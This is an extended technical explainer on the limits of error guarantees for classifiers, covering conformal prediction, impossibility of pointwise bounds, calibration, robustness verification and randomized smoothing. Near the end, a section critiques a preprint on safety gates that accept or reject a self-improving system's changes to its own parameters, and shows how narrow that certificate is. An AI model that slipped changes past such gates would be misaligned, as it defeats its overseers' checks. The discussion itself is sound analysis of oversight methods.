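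A tight bound may not explain why a network generalizes either. *Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalization, examines compression bounds from 2022 that were the tightest of their time. Most of the bounds' value came from errors introduced by rounding the weights, and very little came from the term that measures the network's complexity. That term also stayed almost constant as the training set grew, although a good measure should reflect how much easier the problem becomes with more data. A different PAC-Bayes bound was tight on two-label versions of three data sets, ranked them correctly by difficulty, and followed the trend as data were added.

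## Can an error bound hold at each input instead of on average?

No useful error bound can hold at each input of a continuous space for every data distribution. A rule that gave valid 95% limits on the chance of error at every input, whatever the distribution, would have to give a limit of 100% at least 95% of the time. Weaker guarantees are possible, including limits on how many inputs can have a high error and guarantees for regions fixed in advance.

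### Prediction sets and conformal prediction

Much of the research on this question concerns prediction sets, which can contain several labels for an input, whereas a classifier gives only one. In the square, the set for a point can contain red, blue, both or neither, and it is in error if the correct label is missing. The set's coverage is the probability that it contains the correct label. A classifier's answer is a prediction set with one member, so its coverage is one minus the classifier's average error.

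Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets, with a chosen coverage, from almost any trained model. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a simple version called split conformal prediction:

1. Train a model on part of the data and keep n other examples for calibration.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly a label fits an input, according to the model.
3. Compute the score of the correct label for each calibration example, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
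4. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the model gives each point a probability of being red, and a label's score is one minus the probability the model gives that label. With 999 calibration points and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, each set contains every colour to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. A point rated 80% red gets a set with only red, and a point rated 60% red gets a set with both colours.

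The calibration points and the new point come from the same distribution, so the new point's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct label. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. With a poor model the sets are larger, but they still have 90% coverage.

This 90% is an average over inputs. Barber points out in the lecture slides *Distribution-free inference* that sets can average 90% by always succeeding for 90% of people and always failing for the other 10%.

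### The point-mass proof

A pointwise guarantee would rule out such failures by requiring at least 90% coverage at each input, with the probability taken over the n data points and the new label.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can give a useful error bound at each input for every distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved a general version by adding a tiny point mass to the distribution.

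Let P be any distribution on the square in which no single input has positive probability, such as the uniform one with every point red. For any point x, let Q be the distribution that produces x with the label blue with a tiny probability ε, and otherwise draws from P. Under Q, x has positive probability, so the guarantee must hold there. Its label is blue with probability one, because P has no mass at x. A valid method must therefore include blue in its set for x at least 90% of the time under Q.

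But the method has only n examples, and the chance that any of them is the added point is at most nε. When none is, the data are exactly like a sample from the original distribution. So under the original distribution, the method must include blue at x at least 90% − nε of the time. For 10,000 examples and an ε of one in ten billion, that is 89.9999%. Since ε can be arbitrarily close to zero, the method must include blue at x at least 90% of the time.

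The same argument works for red, and at every other point. Each colour is in the set at least 90% of the time, so both are in it at least 80% of the time. A procedure that ignored the data and returned both colours 80% of the time, only red 10% and only blue 10% would also be valid. The result is even worse for numerical outcomes. A doctor's intervals for blood pressure reduction would have to be infinitely long at least 90% of the time to have this guarantee.

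The no-free-lunch theorem shows only that each algorithm fails on some distribution, so it would still allow a method that returns small sets on simple distributions and large ones on difficult distributions. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that their theorem rules out such a method, because it applies to every nonatomic distribution. Even if the whole square is red, a valid method must include blue at each point at least 90% of the time, because its data would almost certainly look the same if that one point were blue.

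### The same proof for a classifier's errors

Suppose a tester has a rule that uses test data from a finished classifier to set an upper limit U(x) on its pointwise error at each input x. The rule is valid at 95% confidence if, for every distribution and every x outside a set of probability zero, U(x) is at least as high as the pointwise error at x in at least 95% of tests.

To adapt the proof, choose any x and add a point mass of size ε there, with a label that differs from the classifier's answer. In the changed world the classifier's pointwise error at x is 1, so a valid rule must give U(x) = 1 in at least 95% of tests. The n test points all miss the added mass with probability at least 1 − nε, so in the original world U(x) = 1 in at least 95% − nε of tests. This holds for every ε > 0, so U(x) = 1 in at least 95% of tests in the original world.

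The rule must therefore give the useless limit of 100% at every point, in at least 95% of tests, under every nonatomic distribution. This holds even if the classifier makes no errors and the tester has a billion correct answers. She could do equally well without data by reporting 100% in a random 95% of tests and 0% in the rest.

Knowing that inputs are uniform over the square does not help the tester, even though it rules out worlds where a single point has positive probability. The two-worlds argument still works if we replace the point with a tiny patch of mass p. In a world where the classifier is wrong throughout the patch, the rule must report 100% at almost every point of the patch in at least 95% of tests, so in the original world it must do so in at least 95% − np of tests. We can divide the square into patches as small as we like, so the limit must be 100% at almost every point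 in at least 95% of tests. Lee and Barber note that knowing the input distribution does not help with a related result of theirs either, because the proof relies only on uncertainty about the labels. A cap on how quickly labels can change between neighbouring points would help, but that is an assumption about the labels, not the inputs.

### Estimating label probabilities

The proof so far assumes that the bound must be valid at every input. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies a much weaker requirement. Labels are now noisy, and an analyst wants an interval for the probability that a new point is red. The interval must contain this probability 90% of the time, averaged over data sets and new inputs, so it may fail throughout a tenth of the square.

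Suppose a fair coin decides every label in the square. If the analyst knew that the probability of red was the same everywhere, she could use 10,000 labels to estimate it to within about 0.8 percentage points at 90% confidence. Barber proves that without this knowledge, her 90% confidence interval must have an expected length of at least 0.9, out of a possible 1, however many examples she has.

The reason is that, if no input occurs twice, the analyst's data cannot distinguish this world from one where each point has its own probability of red, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. She has only one label from each point, and that label is red half the time in both worlds. In the second world, the interval must contain the new point's random probability 90% of the time. The data carry no information about that probability, so an interval of length L contains it with probability L. The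 expected length must therefore be at least 0.9, and it is the same in the first world because the data have the same distribution.

Angelopoulos and colleagues make such comparisons exact by replacing the continuous input space with a finite list of inputs, so long that a sample almost never contains the same input twice. With 10,000 examples and a list of a trillion inputs, the chance of any repeat is about 0.005%.

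As Barber notes in the slides, the analyst could do just as well without data. She could give the interval from 0 to 1 with probability 90% and an empty interval otherwise, for an expected length of 0.9. More generally, any valid interval must also contain the label, with red counted as 1 and blue as 0, at least 90% of the time. Estimating a coin's bias is normally much easier than predicting its next toss, but under these conditions an interval for the bias must be wide enough to predict the toss too.

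The minimum length depends on how noisy the labels are. By Barber's formula, it is 0.83 if every point is red with probability 30%, 0.5 if the probability is 10%, 0.05 if it is 1%, and zero if the labels have no noise. In the running example, an analyst could treat the classifier's answer as certain at every point and be wrong on at most 0.03% of inputs, if the held-out bound is correct. Barber also constructs a valid procedure whose intervals approach the minimum length whenever the analyst can learn the label probabilities from enough data.

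*Resampled Confidence Regions with Exponential Shrinkage for the Regression Function* (Tamás and Csáji, 2023) constructs valid confidence regions that shrink as data accumulate. The method starts with a class of functions that each give a label probability at every input, and it assumes that the true function is in the class. To test a candidate function, it uses the candidate to generate artificial labels at the observed inputs, and keeps the candidate if the real labels rank as typical among the artificial ones. The true function passes this test with exactly the chosen probability at any sample size. For suitably restricted classes, the functions that pass get closer to the true one as data accumulate. This does not contradict Barber's result, because the closeness is averaged over inputs and a function that passes can still be far from the true one at a particular point.

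### When inputs repeat

The coin argument fails once some inputs occur twice. Suppose an analyst's model gives every point a 50% probability of red, and she has two labels from the same point. She counts red as 1 and blue as 0, subtracts 0.5 from each label and multiplies the results. The noise in the two labels is independent, so the expected product equals the squared error of the model's probability at that point. The products average zero if fair coins decide all the labels, and 1/12 if each point has its own probability of red, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. She can't tell these cases apart with only one label per point, because each label's squared deviation from 0.5 is always 0.25.

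For inputs that occur twice, Lee and Barber use this product to set the width of their intervals. In the earlier example with about 50 matching pairs, the average product has a standard deviation of about 0.035 in the coin world, so a true average of 1/12, or about 0.083, is just large enough to detect.

This also explains why the threshold is the square of the sample size. A sample of n examples contains about n²/2 pairs, and if there are M equally likely inputs, each pair matches with probability 1/M. For an unequal distribution, the effective support size replaces M. When M is well below n², the shortest possible interval has length proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). For a million inputs, this ratio is 0.32 with 10,000 examples and 0.03 with a million. If each input has a probability well above 1/n, the sample contains many labels for each one, and the analyst can compute a separate interval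 for each.

The 32-bit version of the square has 2^64 equally likely inputs, so an analyst would need on the order of 2^32 examples, about 4 billion, before enough inputs repeated to make a difference.

### Which scores can be calibrated?

Calibration is a weaker requirement than a correct probability at each input, because inputs with the same score may have very different probabilities. For example, a forecaster who used the overall share of red in the square as the probability of red at every point would be perfectly calibrated.

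Engineers often adjust a trained classifier's scores to improve its calibration. Three popular methods, Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration, each fit an increasing curve that converts old scores into new ones. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that no such method can guarantee calibration for every classifier and distribution, even as the amount of data grows without limit. The curve never gives two different scores the same new value, so if the old scores vary continuously, the analyst still has at most one label for each exact score, just as she had at most one for each exact input. At 90% confidence, the margin of error such a method can guarantee never falls below 20 percentage points.

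An analyst can avoid the problem by dividing the scores into a fixed number of bins and giving every input in a bin the same probability, the observed share of red labels there. Gupta and colleagues prove an explicit bound for this method. If a bin contains N calibration points with label variance V, and there are B bins, then with probability at least 1 − α the observed share in every bin differs from the true share by at most

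√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N.

With ten bins, 1,000 calibration points in each and 90% confidence, the margin is at most about 7 percentage points. It falls to 1.7 percentage points in a bin where all the labels agree. Some equal-width bins can contain very few points, so Gupta and colleagues recommend using a small part of the calibration data to choose boundaries that give each bin about the same number. The guarantee still covers only the average over each bin. In a bin that is 30% red, each input could have a label that is always red or always blue.

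### What an average bound implies for regions and inputs

The tester's limit of r = 0.03% on the average error, from 10,000 correct answers, also limits the error in smaller regions. By the argument in the first section, the error in a region of mass d is at most r/d:

| Mass of the region | Highest error the bound allows there |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 30% |
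| 0.03% or less | 100% |

A similar argument limits the share of inputs that can have a high pointwise error. If a share s of inputs each have an error above t, they contribute at least s × t to the average error, so s is at most r/t. With r = 0.03%, at most 3% of inputs have a pointwise error above 1%, at most 0.3% have one above 10%, and at most 0.06% have one above 50%.

The tester can use all these limits together without further correction. They follow from one bound on the average error, so they all hold whenever that bound does, which is at least 95% of the time. They even apply to regions chosen after seeing the test results.

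These limits are compatible with the impossibility theorem because they do not identify which inputs have high error. A randomly drawn input has at most a 3% chance of having a pointwise error above 1%, but a user can't tell from the bound whether a particular input is above that level.

### Regions fixed in advance

A pointwise guarantee fails because an exact input never occurs in the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore suggest conditioning on events that occur many times. An analyst can divide the input space into regions before looking at the calibration data, then compute a separate conformal threshold from the examples in each region. Coverage is at least 1 − α within every region that has positive probability. The same division lets a tester count a classifier's errors in each region.

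In the medical example, the doctor could divide patients by sex and age group. Her intervals would then be right for at least 95% of patients in each group, such as men under 25. She can still fit one prediction model to all her training data, but she needs at least 19 calibration patients in a group to get a finite interval for it. With finer groups, each patient's guarantee applies to a group of more similar people, but the doctor needs more calibration data, and the guarantee is still only an average over the group.

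An analyst can also group examples by their correct label. If a disease affects 5% of patients, prediction sets with 90% overall coverage could omit the correct label for every sick patient. Setting separate thresholds for sick and healthy patients guarantees 90% coverage for each group. With fewer than nine calibration examples of sick patients, though, every prediction set would have to include "sick".

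### Every region above a given size

Guarantees for fixed groups do not protect patients in a group that the analyst overlooked. Barber and colleagues therefore consider a guarantee of 95% coverage in every region that contains at least 10% of the population, whatever its shape. A method with 99.5% coverage overall meets this guarantee by the r/d limit, since 0.5% divided by 0.1 is 5%.

This solution widens the intervals everywhere, regardless of where prediction is hard. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do much better when no single input has positive probability. Suppose every patient's outcome is normally distributed around the best prediction, with the same standard deviation of 5 mmHg. Intervals 19.6 mmHg long, centered on the best prediction, then have 95% coverage in every region. But a distribution-free method that guarantees 95% coverage in every region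 containing at least 10% of patients must give intervals that average at least 28.1 mmHg, even with unlimited data. If regions can contain as few as 1% of patients, the minimum is 34.8 mmHg.

The extra length is needed because the analyst cannot tell random misses from systematic ones. Suppose the shorter interval misses 5% of patients at random. Her data would look the same if the population were a very long list of patients with fixed outcomes, since no patient appears twice in her data. The missed patients on that list would form a region where the interval always fails. Adding an equal number of other patients would expand the region to 10% of the population, and the interval would fail for half the patients in it. To keep the failure rate at 5% in every region of that size, the interval can miss only about 0.5% of patients overall.

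The same applies to classifiers. An average error of 1% could come from noise that affects every point equally, or from tiny patches where the classifier is always wrong. If no input repeats, the test results can look the same in both cases. In the second case, a region of mass 10% that contains all the patches has an error of 10%, which equals the r/d limit.

### Choosing a family of regions

A patient is more likely to want accurate predictions for people similar to her than for a scattered collection of patients who happen to have unusual outcomes. Barber and colleagues therefore also study guarantees for a chosen family of regions, such as every disc in the square with a mass of at least 10%. The discs can overlap, so this is stronger than a guarantee for a few fixed cells.

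Their method is a variant of split conformal prediction. For a new input, it considers every region in the family that contains the input and has enough calibration points. It computes a threshold from the points in each of these regions and uses the largest threshold. The resulting intervals have the required coverage in every region of the family with enough mass, whatever the distribution. However, finding the largest threshold may take too much computation, and a large family can make the intervals very wide.

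The intervals' width depends on the family's VC dimension, which measures how freely its regions can pick out subsets of points. For discs in the square it is 3. If the VC dimension is well below δn/(ln n)², where n is the number of calibration points and δ the smallest mass covered, the intervals are close to the best this method could produce if the analyst knew the distribution. With 10,000 points and δ = 10%, δn/(ln n)² is about 12. The theorem includes an unspecified constant, so it does not establish that 10,000 points are enough.

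With many input features, even simple families of regions can be too large. The half-spaces of a d-dimensional space, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, have a VC dimension of d + 1. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, so the VC dimension is 30,001. Barber and colleagues prove that, for n examples and a dimension of at least 2n + 2, a guarantee for half-spaces has the same lower bound on length as a guarantee for all regions. With 10,000 examples, that threshold is 20,002, which these images exceed. This result applies to methods that must be valid for all exchangeable data. For methods that need only be valid for independent draws, their proof requires a dimension far above n².

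In the slides, Barber describes two other ways to adapt conformal prediction to individual inputs. One sets the threshold using calibration points near the new input, such as its nearest neighbours, and gives a local version of the coverage guarantee. The other estimates the full distribution of outcomes at each input and computes the scores from that estimate. Average coverage is guaranteed even if the estimate is poor. If the estimate approaches the true distribution with more data, coverage at each input also approaches the target, but that requires assumptions about how outcomes vary between inputs.

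## Which assumptions extend labelled points to a guarantee over a region?

A labelled point gives information about its neighbours only if we assume a minimum distance between points with different labels, or a limit on how quickly the score that determines the label can change. Under either assumption, finitely many labelled points can determine the correct label throughout a region. Guaranteeing that a classifier is correct there also requires a proof that its output stays the same around those points. Engineers can often prove this by analysing the classifier, but data alone cannot prove the assumption about the labels.

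### Labels that keep their distance

Suppose any two inputs with different labels are more than 0.1 apart, where distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. The points within 0.1 of an input then form a square box with sides of 0.2. If the input at the centre is red, every other input in the box must be red too. This assumption rules out the flawed world in the two-worlds argument, because a blue pocket inside a red area would have red inputs less than 0.1 away.

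A grid of 25 such boxes covers the unit square, so 25 labelled centres are enough. In d dimensions the number is 5^d:

| Dimensions | Boxes with sides of 0.2 | Boxes with sides of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10 billion |
| 784 | about 10^548 | 10^784 |

The last row corresponds to MNIST images, so nobody could label a full grid even for small greyscale pictures.

The last column allows for the possibility that the centre of a box has no label, because it may lie in a gap where no input ever falls. The square can contain two colours only if such gaps separate them. Without gaps, the assumption would force the whole square to be one colour, because you could get from any point to any other in steps shorter than 0.1, and the colour cannot change at any step. If a centre has no label, the tester can use boxes with sides of 0.1. Any one labelled input in such a box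 determines the colour of all the others, because no two points in the box are more than 0.1 apart.

Random test points can provide the same guarantee in the square. Suppose inputs never fall in a vertical strip 0.12 wide, and are red to its left and blue to its right. After 10,000 random tests, every point of the square almost certainly lies within 0.1 of a tested one. An input that close to a test point must share its label, because the strip is wider than 0.1, so the tester knows the label of every input that can occur. She also learns that no input can occur within 0.1 of both a red and a blue test point.

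### Scores that change slowly

Some labels come from comparing a quantity with a threshold. For example, a lake is safe to swim in where the concentration of a pollutant is below a legal limit. Suppose the concentration has a Lipschitz constant of L, which means that it differs between any two points by at most L times the distance between them. If the concentration is 20 micrograms per litre below the limit at one spot, and L is 2 micrograms per litre per metre, the water is safe everywhere less than 10 metres away. In general, if the measured quantity is m away from the threshold at one point, every point less than m/L away has the same label.

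The settled boxes shrink near the boundary between labels, because the margin falls to zero there. Suppose a point in the square is red if its first coordinate is larger than its second, and the score is the difference between them. A move of a given distance can raise one coordinate and lower the other by that amount, which changes the score by twice the distance, so L is 2. With a suitable arrangement of boxes, 2,046 measured points settle all but about 0.1% of the square. Halving the unsettled area takes about twice as many points, and no finite number settles every point off the diagonal. The tester needs to measure the score at each point, because the margin cannot be worked out from the colour alone.

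*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) connects the two assumptions. If red and blue inputs are always at least 2r apart, each point can be given a score: its distance from the nearest possible blue input minus its distance from the nearest possible red one, all divided by 2r. The score is at least 1 at every red input and at most −1 at every blue one, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/r, so it cannot cross zero within a distance r of any input. So if inputs with different labels are more than 0.1 apart, there is a classifier that is right at every input and keeps the same answer when the input moves by up to 0.05. However, a developer would have to know where all possible inputs lie to construct it exactly.

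### Smoothness and average error

A weaker smoothness assumption allows noisy labels and gives a guarantee about average error. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, study the nearest-neighbour vote, assuming that each label's probability changes gradually between inputs and is close to 50% for only a small share of them. Under these assumptions, the gap between the vote's error and the Bayes error shrinks at a known rate as examples accumulate. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out any such rate if nothing is known about the distribution.

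In a standard case, the excess error is proportional to n^(−2/(d+2)) for n examples in d dimensions, and no method can improve on this rate. Halving the excess takes 4 times as many examples in two dimensions, 64 times as many in 10, and about 10^118 times as many in 784. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta also show that this method's error depends on how much label probabilities change per unit of probability mass, rather than per unit of distance. Sudden changes add little error where inputs are rare or where one label remains much more likely than the other. To turn the rate into a numerical bound, a developer would still need to know how smooth the label probabilities are.

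### Proving that a network's answer does not change

Once the tester has a labelled point within 0.1 of every possible input, she could give each new input the label of its nearest labelled point instead of using the trained classifier. This rule is right for every possible input if inputs with different labels are always more than 0.1 apart. A neural network that labels the same points correctly may still change its answer between them. To guarantee the network's answers, she must prove that it gives the known label throughout each box.

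Formal verification tools attempt this by bounding the network's outputs over a whole box of inputs at once. They start with a range for each input coordinate and derive a range for every later number in the network. If a unit computes 2x − 3y + 1, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output is between 0.9 and 1.9. If the range for the final red score lies entirely above the range for the final blue score, the network classifies every point in the box as red.

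Simple ranges are often too wide to prove anything, because they are calculated as if numbers varied independently even when they depend on the same inputs. For example, x − x is always zero, but if x's range is 0.2 wide, this method gives x − x a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Better tools use linear bounds that keep track of these dependencies, and split the problem into smaller cases if the result is still inconclusive. They end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

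*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 of these tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for that network let only one pixel vary.

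The results are weaker for image classifiers when every pixel can vary at once. The table covers three networks trained to make proofs easier, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the tool proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Images | Allowed change to each pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
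|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

These boxes are small. A change of 8 is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a third of the 0.1 in the separation example. Larger boxes would need fewer labelled points, but the network would have to give the same answer over more inputs.

Tools can check an entire input space if it has few dimensions. One group of problems in the competition concerns networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that certify the safety of control systems. These systems have only two to six state variables, and the tool must prove the required properties for every state within stated limits. The designers write those properties as formulas, so the proof needs no labelled examples.

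Verification tools can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds each result, so the exact and rounded results can disagree very close to a boundary between answers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that someone else can check.

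### Networks with a built-in limit

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing exactly how many of a network's answers stay the same under every small change to the input is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every network. An engineer can avoid this calculation by designing the network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which means that each score changes by at most the distance the input moves. If red's score is higher than blue's, the answer then stays red for any move shorter than half the difference.

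*LipNeXt* (2026) scales this design to networks with billions of parameters. On ImageNet, it improves certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by 3% for small changes to the input and 8% for larger ones. More training data also helps, but slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, reports that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also reports that a network trained on 300 million generated images keeps 74% accuracy under simulated attacks, but nobody has certified that figure.

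### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for networks that are too large or complicated to analyse directly. An engineer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier. Nearby inputs produce similar collections of noisy copies, so the share of votes for each answer changes only gradually as the input moves.

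Cohen and colleagues proved the standard theorem in 2019, and *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) applies it to a newer type of network. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network gives its most common answer with probability p, where p is above 50%. That answer then remains the most common one for every input within a Euclidean distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

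An engineer can only estimate p by sampling, using the same exact binomial limit as for a held-out test. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.97% at 95% confidence, and with σ = 0.25 the certified distance is about 0.86. If only 200 copies are used and all agree, p is at least 98.5% and the distance is about 0.54. In tests on network intrusion detectors, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies and found that accuracy under actual attacks was up to 30 percentage points above the certified level.

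The 95% is a confidence level over the random noise, so the certificate for any one input could be wrong. But the certificate covers every point within the certified distance. This is possible because the engineer knows how the noise limits changes in the vote and can run the network at the same input as often as she likes. A held-out test cannot provide such coverage for the correct labels, because she knows of no similar limit on how they change.

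*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. On CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 86% for input changes that add up to at most 0.5 across all coordinates, compared with 70% for the best earlier method it lists. The calculation treats the network as locally linear, so these certificates also depend on how accurate that approximation is.

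### Unchanged answers and correct answers

All these methods prove that a network's answer is constant across a region, not that it is correct. A classifier that calls every input red would pass every such test. Certified accuracy also requires the answer to be correct at the labelled test image, and it assumes that the image's neighbours have the same label. For an unlabelled image, these methods can prove that the network would give the same answer to all the image's neighbours, but that answer could be wrong for all of them.

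The assumption that nearby points share a correct label can also fail. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* distinguishes two definitions of error near an input. A classifier fails under the first if its answer at any nearby point differs from the correct label of the original input, and under the second if its answer differs from the correct label of the nearby point itself. Suppose the label depends on which coordinate is larger, and each coordinate can move by up to 0.01. Even a perfect classifier then fails under the first definition for about 4% of inputs in the unit square, because they are close enough to the diagonal for their correct label to change.

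The second definition matches what a user wants, but to apply it the tester needs to know the correct labels around each test point. Separation or a known Lipschitz constant for the true score can supply those labels. Without such an assumption, she can test only for errors under the first definition.

### Why being right nearby is hard to learn

Learning to classify every nearby input correctly can be impossible even when ordinary learning is trivial. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* proves this using a distribution over bit strings whose first two bits are always equal. One rule labels each string by its first bit, and another by its second. Both rules fit every example from this distribution, so a learner can return either and make no errors on such inputs.

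Flipping one of the first two bits makes the two rules disagree, so whatever the learner returns for the altered input is wrong under one of them. If a coin toss decides which rule is true, the expected share of inputs that are one flip away from an error is at least half, however many examples the learner has.

Knowing the input distribution can help, depending on how far an input can move. In the same work, the learner must find a rule that labels an input 1 only if certain bits are all 1. If all inputs of n bits are equally likely, the learner can succeed with a reasonable number of examples as long as the number of flipped bits grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If the number grows faster, random examples are not enough. A learner that can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses needs only n questions to identify the rule everywhere. It starts with all bits set to 1 and switches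 each one to 0 in turn to see whether the label changes.

When inputs have many dimensions, even a rare error can be close to most of them. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* describes a 2018 result by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody for inputs of n random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, changing a number of bits proportional to √n is enough to turn half of all inputs into ones it gets wrong. For inputs of 10,000 bits, about 116 changes are enough, regardless of which inputs make up the 1%.

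Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar result in 2018 for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, if a classifier is wrong on 0.03% of inputs, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most about 0.15, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. In the square, by contrast, a single small patch of errors is usually several tenths away from a random input. In high dimensions, a held-out test that limits average error is therefore little evidence that errors are far from typical inputs. These results apply only if the classifier makes some errors, so they do not rule out the perfect classifier that separated labels would allow.

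### Checking the assumptions against data

A single pair of examples with different labels can refute an assumption of separation if the two are too close together. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the closest training images with different labels, defining distance as the largest difference in any coordinate, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. It was 0.737 for MNIST, 0.212 for CIFAR-10, 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet and 0.094 for SVHN, a collection of house-number images. The SVHN figure is below 0.1, so the assumption in the covering example is false for those images.

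Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN images before obtaining that figure, because one picture appeared twice with different labels and another was very noisy. The ImageNet subset contained three pairs of identical pictures with conflicting labels. If the labels on such duplicates are accepted as correct, the classes are not separated by any distance. Removing the duplicates is reasonable if the labels are mistakes, but deciding that they are mistakes is a judgement about the labels rather than a measurement of distance.

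No finite sample can confirm separation, because later data may contain a closer pair of points with different labels. The smallest distance found so far is only an upper limit on the true separation, and a certificate needs a lower limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not determine the underlying distribution. They conclude that a robust and accurate classifier exists for all inputs only if the data sets represent every input that can occur.

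A tester can still bound how often new inputs violate the assumption. She uses the training images to set a distance, then checks whether any held-out image lies closer than that to a training image with a different label. For MNIST the distance was 0.737, and none of the 10,000 test images violated it. The exact binomial bound therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.03% of new images from the same distribution would violate it. This is another average guarantee, and it determines a new image's label only if some training image lies within that distance.

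The same problem affects Lipschitz constants. If two nearby examples have very different scores, the constant must be large, as *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out for training points from different classes. The data can therefore show that a proposed constant is too small, but not that it is large enough. An engineer can calculate a valid upper limit for a network from its weights, but she can't do this for the process that determines the correct labels, because it has no weights.

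*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer network can have perfect certified accuracy on any data set in which examples with different labels are separated. The network reproduces a nearest-neighbour rule, so its size grows with the number of examples. The proof covers those examples and their surroundings, but not new inputs elsewhere.

### A claim of error-free verification

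*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) contrasts classifiers that must sometimes err with verifiers that never do. In this preprint, a system repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. Scrivens proves that if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features a classifier uses, a classifier that never accepts an unsafe change can never accept a safe one either.

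The proposed verifier starts from parameters already shown to be safe by a margin m. If the system's behaviour has Lipschitz constant L with respect to its parameters, every change smaller than m/L is safe, and the verifier accepts exactly those changes. This is the same argument as for the polluted lake, with parameters in place of positions.

The argument is valid, but the contrast between classification and verification is misleading. The verifier also sorts changes into two groups, and a classifier could use the same rule if one of its features were the distance from the starting parameters. The impossibility theorem would not apply to that classifier, because no unsafe change lies within m/L and so the two groups do not overlap there. The verifier avoids errors because someone has supplied a margin and a Lipschitz constant. Anyone who had to infer the constant from examples would face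 the problem described above.

The guarantee also covers only the situations in which someone measured the margin. In the companion preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a small network steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and "safe" means avoiding them on a fixed list of 100 routes. The certificate extends safety from one setting of the network to nearby settings, but only for those routes.

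Scrivens first estimated the constant for this network from 300 perturbations and multiplied the largest value by 2.5 as a precaution. That gave a radius of about 0.007, and all 200 changes tested inside it were safe. Scrivens also calculated provable constants for networks of different sizes, which gave radii that fell from 0.009 for 84 parameters to 0.00003 for 17,408. For the larger networks, the proven guarantee therefore covers only very small changes.

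For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, Scrivens again relied on an estimated constant and described the zero-error result as conditional on it. The experiment varied 147,456 added parameters, and a change counted as safe if it less than doubled a measure of the model's prediction error. All 50 changes tested inside the chosen radius of 2.53 were safe. Without the constant, that result still allows up to 5.8% of such changes to be unsafe, at 95% confidence. The reported margin of 16.31 and constant of 0.168 would give a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the size of the starting parameters. Eight of 100 changes tested outside the cap were unsafe. If any of those eight was smaller than 97, the estimated constant was too low for the radius it implied.

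## Can a classifier that abstains guarantee the answers it gives?

A classifier that can abstain can guarantee that every answer it gives is right if the true labelling rule belongs to a known hypothesis class, but it may have to abstain on almost every input. Without a known class, held-out data can still bound the average error among the answers, but that bound is guaranteed only while the input distribution stays the same.

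### Answering only where all consistent rules agree

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces may reply "I don't know" but never gives a wrong answer. A program that always replies "I don't know" would meet this requirement, so they also require that, with high probability, the program abstains on only a small share of inputs. Their algorithm lists every rule in the class that fits the training examples and answers only when they all give the same label. The true rule fits the examples, so it is on the list, and any label they all give must be correct.

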